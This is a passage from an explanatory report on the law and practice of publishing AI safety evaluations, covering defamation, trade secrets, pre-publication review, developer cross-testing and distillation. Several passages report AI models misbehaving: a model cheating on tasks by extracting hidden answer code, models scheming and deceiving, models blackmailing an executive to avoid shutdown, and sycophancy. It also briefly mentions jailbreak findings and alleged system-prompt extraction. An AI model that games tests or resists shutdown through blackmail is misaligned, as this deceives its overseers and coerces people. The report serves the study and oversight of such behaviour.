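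The university could defend the sentence as a scientific conclusion, though a poor one, in a paper that explained all this. In an advertisement, the sentence is a specific, measurable claim, and adding "tests prove" would let Model X's developer challenge the choice of prompts directly. "Model X failed four times as often as Model Y on these prompts" would be much safer in both the paper and the advertisement, though still unflattering to Model X.

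The statement "Model X's maker hides its risks" accuses the company of knowingly concealing risks, which the test cannot show. The developer may never have seen these failures, or may have published worse ones itself. The university would have a defense if it set out facts that readers could check, such as a safety report that omitted a known problem, and presented concealment as its own interpretation. A well-known developer would also find it hard to prove actual malice. A rival that made the accusation in its marketing could not rely on the actual malice requirement to defend against a Lanham Act claim, and its obvious interest in harming a competitor would not help it persuade a jury.

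British courts disagreed over a similar sentence by the science writer Simon Singh, who wrote in 2008 that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments". A High Court judge read this as a factual accusation of deliberate dishonesty. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that it was opinion, and the association dropped the case, which Singh had spent about two years defending.

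### Anti-SLAPP laws

A *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost and stress of defending against it. Most US states have laws against such suits. In California, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning, such as speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Evidence gathering usually stops while the judge decides, which saves the defendant a lot of money.

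The university would naturally benefit from California's law, but the law largely excludes rivals. A business that sells goods or services generally cannot use the law to defend factual statements about a competitor's products if the statements were aimed at customers and made to promote the business's own products. Model Y's developer could still ask a court to dismiss a weak case in the ordinary way, as VICE did in Delaware, but it would lose the special procedure and the near-automatic recovery of legal fees.

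Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court, and those that apply them do so only to state claims, not to federal ones such as those under the Lanham Act. A developer that can choose where to sue therefore has a reason to avoid California.

The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024 and gave member states until May 7, 2026, to write it into national law. They must let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant has to show that its claim is not manifestly unfounded. Courts must also be able to order abusive claimants to pay costs, and to impose penalties or similar measures on them. The directive expressly covers academic freedom, so an evaluation of AI safety should qualify as public participation.

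However, the directive applies only to civil cases with cross-border implications. A US developer suing a Dutch university in Amsterdam would meet that condition, but a Dutch developer suing the same university over a purely Dutch matter might not, unless national law went further. The directive also protects people in the EU against some foreign judgments. Dutch courts would have to refuse to recognize a judgment the US developer won in an American court if they would consider the case manifestly unfounded or abusive under Dutch law. Rivals get less protection because, under the directive's preamble, public participation should not normally include advertising and marketing.

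### Comparative advertising in the EU

The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising allows a company to name a competitor in an advertisement under certain conditions. The comparison must not mislead, must cover products that meet the same needs, and must be objective and concern features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. The advertiser may not denigrate the competitor's products, but an unfavorable result is not in itself denigration.

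Failure rates on a well-described test could meet these conditions. A claim that a model is "four times as unsafe" probably would not, because customers could not verify it without knowing what "unsafe" meant. Courts can require the advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims, and may treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. In the US, Model X's developer would normally have to prove its case.

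The EU's highest court decided in a 2006 dispute between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt that an advertiser may leave out the details of a comparison if it tells people where and how they can readily check them. This condition can be hard to meet for AI safety tests. Model Y's developer may have good reasons to withhold prompts that would help someone make a weapon, but if customers cannot check the comparison, the developer may not be able to advertise the result at all.

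### The UK Defamation Act 2013

English defamation law is harder on critics than American law in one important respect, because the defendant has to prove that a factual statement is substantially true. Parliament offset this in the Defamation Act 2013, which lets a company that trades for profit sue only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The Act also provides defenses for honest opinion and for publication that the defendant reasonably believed to be in the public interest. If the defendant lives outside the UK, the court can hear the case only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it.

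One section of the Act protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific or academic journals. The statement must concern a scientific or academic matter, and the editor and at least one independent expert must have reviewed its scientific merit. The defense fails if the claimant proves malice. It could help the university if a journal accepts its paper, but it does not cover preprints or company blog posts. The Act does not make clear whether peer-reviewed papers from AI conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, count as journal articles.

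A company can sue separately for *malicious falsehood*, the English counterpart of product disparagement, but it must prove that the statement was false and that the defendant acted with malice. Rivals must also follow UK rules on comparative advertising, which still resemble the EU's. The UK's anti-SLAPP legislation, passed in 2023, covers only speech connected with economic crime, so it would probably not help a researcher sued in London by a developer over a safety test.

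## When does secrecy law or a confidentiality agreement block publication?

Truth is a strong defense when a developer sues over criticism of its model, but it does not help someone accused of revealing a secret. The risk of such an accusation is small for a university that tests a model through an ordinary account. It is much larger for evaluators who have seen a developer's internal documents or unreleased models, because they have usually signed an agreement about what they may publish.

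### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in US federal court when someone misuses their trade secrets, and state laws allow similar claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

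Bad test results fit this definition poorly. A typical trade secret, such as a training method, gives its owner a head start over competitors. Model X's developer benefits if customers don't know about the 12% failure rate, but that is not a head start. The developer could still argue that the results qualify, because since 2016 the definition has referred to people who could profit from "disclosure or use" of the information, and a rival could profit from advertising Model X's internal failure rates. The argument is stronger for internal results that show which safety methods failed, because they would save a competitor from repeating the mistakes.

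The company must also show misappropriation, which usually means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it despite a duty to keep it secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaching a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, notes that every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering, even of a product built with secret information. A company that sells a product takes the risk that buyers will study it. The university got its 12% figure by testing a public product itself, so it did not take a secret from anyone.

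Collecting data on a very large scale is less safe. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A thousand prompts fall far below that scale, but a distillation campaign might reach it.

### How a contract changes the position

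Under US law, reverse engineering a product is not clearly trade secret misappropriation just because the terms of service ban it. The statute lists breaking a promise of secrecy as an improper means, but a promise not to study a product is not a promise to keep a secret. If the university reworded its prompts to distinguish a filter's refusals from Model Y's own, it might breach its contract, but it would have a good defense to a trade secret claim.

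Confidentiality agreements have a much greater effect. An evaluator who lawfully receives a secret under a duty to protect it can still commit misappropriation by publishing it. Unlike a contract claim, a misappropriation claim can also reach people who signed nothing. For example, a newspaper may be liable under the statute if it prints a secret knowing that the evaluator who leaked it had a duty of confidentiality.

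A company that wins a trade secret suit can recover its losses and the defendant's gains, and the court can forbid further disclosure. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can also award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

### Exceptions for free speech and wrongdoing

The EU's trade secrets directive of 2016 uses nearly the same definition. It also allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a publicly available product. But under its preamble, a contract can forbid reverse engineering unless national law limits such contracts. A ban in the terms of service therefore probably matters more in a European trade secret case than in an American one.

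The directive has exceptions that the US Act lacks. A court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, or revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The second exception might cover an evaluator who revealed that a developer had knowingly published false safety results. A high failure rate is not wrongdoing in itself, so an evaluator who published one would have to rely on freedom of expression, which courts balance against the company's interests. The exceptions apply only to trade secret claims, so national law determines whether the developer could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

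The UK kept its regulations implementing the directive after leaving the EU, and English courts have long recognized a public interest defense in confidentiality cases.

The US Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect publication. A publisher has to rely on the First Amendment, and courts have ruled both ways. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting Ford's internal documents on his website, although he had probably broken the state's trade secret law. In 2003, in a case about code for unlocking DVDs, California's Supreme Court held that courts could sometimes forbid the publication of trade secrets. Anyone who has personally promised confidentiality is in a weaker position. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Cohen v. Cowles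 Media* (1991) that the First Amendment did not excuse newspapers that had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret.

### Which of an evaluator's materials can be secret?

A model's ordinary answers are hard to claim as secrets, because the developer sends them to any customer who asks. Scores that a tester calculates from those answers are the tester's own work.

It is less clear whether system prompts are trade secrets. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps, so those cannot be secret. A developer that hides its system prompt has a better claim, but a weaker one if the model repeats the prompt when simply asked. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, the medical AI company that later sued Doximity, accused another rival, Pathway Medical, of using a false medical identity and deceptive prompts to extract its system prompt. The alleged false identity may matter more than the prompts,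 because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

Developers have a stronger claim to secrecy over a model's hidden reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. The full text could help a competitor train its own model. But it may also be the best evidence that a model planned to deceive its users, so an evaluator may need to quote it.

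An unreleased model's abilities and release date can plausibly count as secrets too, though most of this information stops being secret when the model is released. Results for a version without safeguards can stay confidential indefinitely, because the developer may never release that version. Internal documents, such as incident reports and records of the computing power used in training, are the easiest to protect.

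Suppose an evaluator ran the 1,000 prompts on a version of Model X without safeguards and counted 700 failures. If the evaluator ran them again through an ordinary account once Model X was public and counted 120 failures, it could publish that second result. It would need the developer's consent to publish the first, although customers could learn from that figure how heavily Model X depends on its safeguards.

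For an evaluator with this kind of access, the confidentiality agreement usually matters more than trade secret law, because it often covers everything the evaluator learns, including results that no court would call a trade secret.

### Review before publication

*Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. METR has been unusually open about its own terms.

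In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a version without safeguards and access to the model's full reasoning. METR (2026) stated at the top of the post that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. According to METR, the review did not change the post's conclusions or soften its tone.

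Some of those conclusions were unflattering, but OpenAI approved a post that included them. According to the post, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

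OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on information that had since become public.

METR has also described what it removed from its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, listed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given the company. He wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. Readers cannot check that claim, but they know what kind of material is missing.

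Sometimes a report summarizes confidential evidence instead of publishing it. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assurances from OpenAI on which its risk assessment relied, including that OpenAI did not use the model for critical safety functions. For its assumption about how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, METR stated in the list only that OpenAI had shared related confidential information. Readers cannot tell how strongly that information supported the assumption. METR added that it had not independently verified the assurances.

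Anthropic had even broader rights over METR's review of part of its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though METR could tell readers about any redactions. During this pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but it used neither power.

The review severely criticized Anthropic's report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of outside evidence. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Private correspondence showed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR published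 that fact, which it could not have learned without confidential access.

METR began its official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a draft on April 14 and, according to METR's list of publications, released the review on May 8. METR did not accuse Anthropic of delaying the review. Anthropic planned to correct its report in response, so METR dropped two of its objections in an updated version and published both. Even a cooperative review can be out of date by the time it is published. When this one came out, Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover.

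In these examples, developers approved criticism they could have blocked. The examples cannot show how often developers block criticism, because an evaluator may not be free to disclose that a developer vetoed a report.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing public models without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks three as having no company involvement. All three are about DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

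### Limits on naming

Some agreements and policies also restrict what evaluators may say about whom they work with. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even among themselves. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a particular kind of task, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to some level of ability. METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because a series of denials would reveal which models they can access. METR may therefore have findings about a model even if it has said nothing about it.

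The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has sometimes withheld the models' names. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it would publish only part of its results and would restrict proprietary and security-sensitive information. That May, it reported that five publicly available models, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The report was useful evidence about the industry, but customers could not use it to choose a safer model, and none of the developers faced the embarrassment that DeWitt thought had made database companies improve their products.

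Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. The public learned about the warning because Anthropic chose to include it, with Apollo's name, in the model's May 2025 system card, the document describing its tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, other system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, which makes it hard to ask those evaluators whether the developer has described their findings fairly.

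### The developers' case for review

Developers have good reasons to want to see a report before publication, most obviously security. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an attractive target for attackers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Even careful evaluators can also reveal a technical detail without realizing that it matters to a competitor. METR thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. It depends on developers for access, so it is not neutral, but it has more experience with these reviews than most of their critics.

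Review before publication can also improve accuracy, because the developer may know that the evaluator used the wrong settings or misread a document. This justifies letting the company comment, but not letting it decide what is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies have fixed opportunities to correct facts and respond to preliminary conclusions, and that auditors record the responses.

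A report may also contain dangerous material, such as a working jailbreak or questions about biological weapons. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of hazardous details. Releasing test questions can spoil the test, because future models may train on them. These are reasons to withhold prompts and transcripts, but they don't justify withholding scores.

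Together, these reasons support letting the company remove specific passages and perhaps briefly delay publication while it fixes a dangerous flaw, but they do not support a general veto. METR wants future agreements to limit review to redactions, and Charnock and colleagues recommend much the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, is more cautious about outside assessment in general. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), it accepts that outside assessment can test safety claims and add independence, but describes its members as using it "where appropriate". A developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can avoid an adverse finding by declining the assessment, without having to veto publication.

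### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator who is fully free to publish may still hold back if the developer is its main source of income. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Developers do give it a significant amount of free model access, which would cost a lot to replace.

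Few evaluators could copy this arrangement. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, far more than most academic laboratories could raise. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between a developer and its evaluator, though the fund would still need rules to stop developers from steering money away from their harshest critics.

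### Standards for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, released a standard called AEF-1 at its launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success or failure. The Forum wants developers and evaluators to use these terms as a baseline for their contracts.

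*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules for a future auditing profession. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and no single client would provide a large part of an auditing firm's income. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15%, but the paper accepts that AI may need a higher cap because there are so few leading developers. It also proposes standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for the auditor with the most lenient terms.

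The paper warns that fixed payment is not enough, because an auditor may still hope a favorable report will bring more work. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require leading developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This is the first US state law of its kind, but it lets companies choose their auditors.

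*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public receives a redacted or summarized version. An unfavorable conclusion should still reach the public, because the report must state the auditor's overall view, any reservations and any areas where the company refused access. If the company withheld information without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what was withheld.

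Neither set of rules binds a developer that has not agreed to it. The standards also offer little help to the university or Model Y's developer, because neither has the kind of access the standards regulate.

### Staff who change employers

People who move from one AI company to another can also remain bound by confidentiality. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, explains that facts an employee learned at work may be trade secrets even if the employee only memorized them. Employees may take their general skills with them.

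Suppose an engineer leaves Model X's developer for Model Y's and remembers from internal tests that Model X often fails when a dangerous request looks like chemistry homework. If the engineer adds 50 such prompts to the new employer's test, Model X's developer can argue that its rival is using a trade secret. A colleague who found the same weakness by experimenting with the public model could lawfully use the same prompts. Model Y's developer would therefore want to keep the engineer off the test team and record who wrote each prompt and why. Under the US Act, a court cannot stop the engineer from taking the job. It can restrict the engineer's work only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the engineer knows.

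Some former employees have also had to promise not to criticize their old company at all. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to make this promise or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in May 2024 after press reports and released most former employees from their promises, but they still had to protect its confidential information.

Evaluators hire from the same small pool of experts. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to run policy research at OpenAI. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but notes that long ones could leave too few qualified auditors. Instead, recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. An auditor that serves several developers might also accidentally pass information between them. To prevent this, the paper suggests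 borrowing "clean teams" from corporate mergers, where the people who see a company's secrets take no part in decisions those secrets could influence.

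## How do AI developers treat findings about one another?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other run tests that their terms of service normally restrict. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. The exercise shows how two rivals behave when they have agreed to criticize each other, which rivals seldom do.

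### The terms of the exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Customers could already use all six models, although Fortune (2026) later wrote that the companies had tested each other's models before release.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models better than they describe the products, since an ordinary customer might have encountered a filter first. In the invented example, the same arrangement would have given Model Y's developer permission to send the harmful prompts and made the developer less likely to mistake a filter's refusal for the model's own.

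The companies have not published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether either one could delay or edit the other's report. They evidently shared at least some results beforehand, because OpenAI was able to publish a response on the same day as Anthropic's findings. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified generally matched its own research priorities, and that GPT-5, launched after the tests, was much better at resisting misuse and less prone to *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user).

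### What each company found

OpenAI's results for Claude were mixed. Both Claude models were very good at keeping a secret that the tester had placed in their hidden instructions, and they matched o3's perfect score on one such test. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to the simple trick of putting a harmful question in the past tense. On tests of factual knowledge without web browsing, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models declined less often but invented more facts.

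A company could use that last result to praise either side. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second gives far more correct answers. OpenAI reported both the refusals and the errors, so readers could decide which mattered more.

Anthropic's most serious criticism was about misuse. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Anthropic also found that o3 was better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, and that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 validated users' delusions most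 often. Every model tested from both companies would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and a clear opportunity.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. That probably made publication easier, and the exercise can't show how Anthropic or OpenAI would have handled a much worse result.

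### Tests built for one's own models

A developer knows its own models best, and this can distort a comparison in either direction. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, which could have favored Claude. In most of its tests, Anthropic connected models to simulated tools through plain text, a method that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which outside users of OpenAI's API could not do.

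One of OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem. Its human red-teamers had developed a set of conversations by looking for weaknesses in specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the other models. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI expected because the conversations targeted its own models. Claude might have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

A few grading errors can noticeably change a model's score on the jailbreak test. OpenAI tried 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each, or about 1,200 prompts per model. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each answer, and the main published measure considered only the worst tenth. Suppose a model answered all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader wrongly gave the maximum harm score to 12 answers, each to a different question. Only 1% of the grades would be wrong, but the model's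 score would fall from a perfect 1.0 to 0.9.

OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and found that the grader often penalized polite or indirect refusals, which were more common from Claude. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI could have embarrassed its rival by publishing the chart without this check. It presented the work only as a pilot and warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from it, but this correction is a good reason to take the rest of its report seriously.

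### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

Between the tests and the reports, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, as WIRED first reported on August 1, 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and it cited its ban on using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

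OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was "industry standard", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Both companies may have described the same work accurately. An engineer who finds that Claude handles self-harm requests better than an unfinished GPT model has evaluated the model's safety and also learned what to fix before launch.

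Anthropic told a reporter that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not clarify how this exception would work alongside the cutoff. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI could have enforced the promise. Anthropic would decide which prompts counted as evaluation and how many were reasonable, and it could change its mind after reading the results. A rival that depends on such a promise would be wise to get it in writing. Anthropic's terms allow for this because they exempt competing uses that the company has expressly approved.

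The two companies still published the results of their joint exercise four weeks after Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access. There is no sign that Anthropic was punishing OpenAI for an adverse finding. It had already restricted another customer for commercial reasons that June, when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. But a developer can also withdraw access because of a bad test result, and the tester may never learn the reason.

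### The agreement that failed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have published a second joint exercise by early December 2026, but they came close to arranging one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a summary by the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data.

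The data promise would have addressed the fear of distillation, but it could also have weakened the tests. If "data" included the models' answers, a company that deleted them would have little evidence to offer when its rival disputed a failure rate. An independent body could keep the transcripts under seal, though nothing suggests that the companies considered this.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the deal collapsed for unknown reasons and offers several possible explanations. One is that a tester with privileged access would learn where its rival's guardrails were weak. That explanation seems less convincing for this deal, which covered only models already on sale. Another is the risk of distillation.

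Liability is another possible explanation. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag. In a lawsuit over harm caused by the model, the warning would be evidence that the company knew of the danger, so a developer might prefer not to receive one. Keeping the warning private would not help much, since the people suing could normally demand to see it. But warnings from universities and contracted evaluators carry the same risk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept those. Ehsan concluded that cross-testing would probably have to be compulsory, because a company that volunteers takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. Neither company has publicly explained why the deal failed, so this remains a guess.

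Other plans for cooperation have continued, but none includes a commitment to publish findings about a competitor. In July 2026 Musk suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and that rivals review models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hope to launch a private standards body by early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

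### Tests published without the rival's agreement

Developers sometimes publish findings about competitors' models without first reaching an agreement. In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known test, a model working as a company's email assistant learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

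Anthropic named its rivals' models next to these figures and released the code so that others could repeat the tests. It left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main comparison because they often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, their rates were 9% and 1%. Leaving them out was reasonable, but readers who saw only the main chart would have thought that OpenAI's models did worse as a group than they did.

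Anthropic later released Petri, which its list of alignment research describes as an open-source tool in which AI agents build test scenarios for other models. In the first published results, from October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied for the best safety profile among 14 models. A rival that suspected Anthropic of favoring its own model could download Petri and change the grader. This is a better safeguard than a right of reply because the rival can show how much the grader affected the results instead of just complaining.

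Scientific papers don't normally print a reply from the maker of a product they criticize, though a newspaper might, and AI developers' reports on rivals' models seldom mention whether the rival saw a draft. Even people who care about AI safety have no settled custom on advance notice. Some want it to remain optional, because people who have to clear a draft with the developer it criticizes may never publish it. The argument for notice is also weaker for a score than for a security flaw, because a developer cannot fix a failure rate of, say, 12% in a week.

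### Do rivals hold back?

There is good evidence that developers test each other's models far more than they publish the results. OpenAI's comparative tests of Claude before the launch of GPT-5 became public because of a dispute over access. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep such results private, since their sales teams can use a list of a competitor's weaknesses and outsiders can use a list of the company's own. It is much harder to tell how often companies also withhold results out of fear or courtesy.

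**Reciprocity** is the best documented of these customs because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it into their exercise. Each accepted criticism in exchange for the right to criticize, and they published on the same day. OpenAI hoped that laboratories would "continue to hold each other accountable". The arrangement also gives each company a reason to be gentle, in case the other is harsh next time. The 2025 reports do not read as if the companies went easy on each other, but one round is too few to tell.

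Retaliation is plausible, but no AI developer is publicly known to have cut off a rival's access because of a published test. That threat matters mainly to companies that need continuing access. A developer could also retaliate with a test of its own. If Model Y's developer publishes an adverse finding about Model X, and Model X's developer responds by publishing a test of Model Y, customers learn something about both models, which is an acceptable outcome for the public. The public loses that information if Model Y's developer expects retaliation and withholds its finding.

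Personal hostility doesn't seem to stop AI developers from criticizing one another publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune. An argument about advertising is easier to start than an evaluation, and the other company can't respond to it with tests.

**Suspicion of self-serving tests** has a firmer basis. In September 2026, Axios (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting for the "safety crown" while both prepared to go public. A higher safety ranking could be worth a lot of money to either. Developers can have other motives too. Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail tests were meant to produce "something to describe to policymakers". A skeptic could fairly ask whether the team chose the scenario for its shock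 value. But the test made Claude look at least as bad as any competing model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win customers.

A developer might be reluctant to criticize a rival's model for flaws its own models share, and people in the industry would have little reason to admit this. The published examples suggest otherwise. Anthropic reported blackmail by its own models as well as other developers', and a finding that includes the tester's own product is more believable. But these are only the cases the company decided to publish. A developer that found a serious flaw in all the leading models and quietly fixed its own first would leave no such record. After the fix, it would also have a better commercial reason to publish. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so a new comparison using them could flatter Claude even if every number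 were correct.

### When testing looks like copying

The dispute over distillation gives developers another reason to distrust a rival's prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that critics replied that distillation is a standard part of AI development and that Anthropic was poorly placed to object after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Both points may be true, but using false accounts to get around a ban is harder to defend than distillation itself.

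In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The US government estimates that such distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

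A sensible detection system would look for large volumes, and it could flag an evaluation too. The invented test needs only 1,000 prompts for each model, but the campaign's 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts. That is fewer than 700 per account, so the university's single account would be busier than the campaign's average account. Serious evaluations can also be much larger. Running 1,000 prompts ten times on five versions of a model, at three levels of reasoning effort, takes 150,000 requests, which is about as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

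Evaluation queries can also resemble queries used to train a competing model. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can produce training data for another model. Evaluators also routinely use models as graders, to save people from reading thousands of answers. Outsiders can't easily prove what a developer did with the answers afterwards. A named account and a published plan should remove most of the suspicion for a university, but they would do less for Model Y's developer, which trains a competing model and could use the answers the next day.

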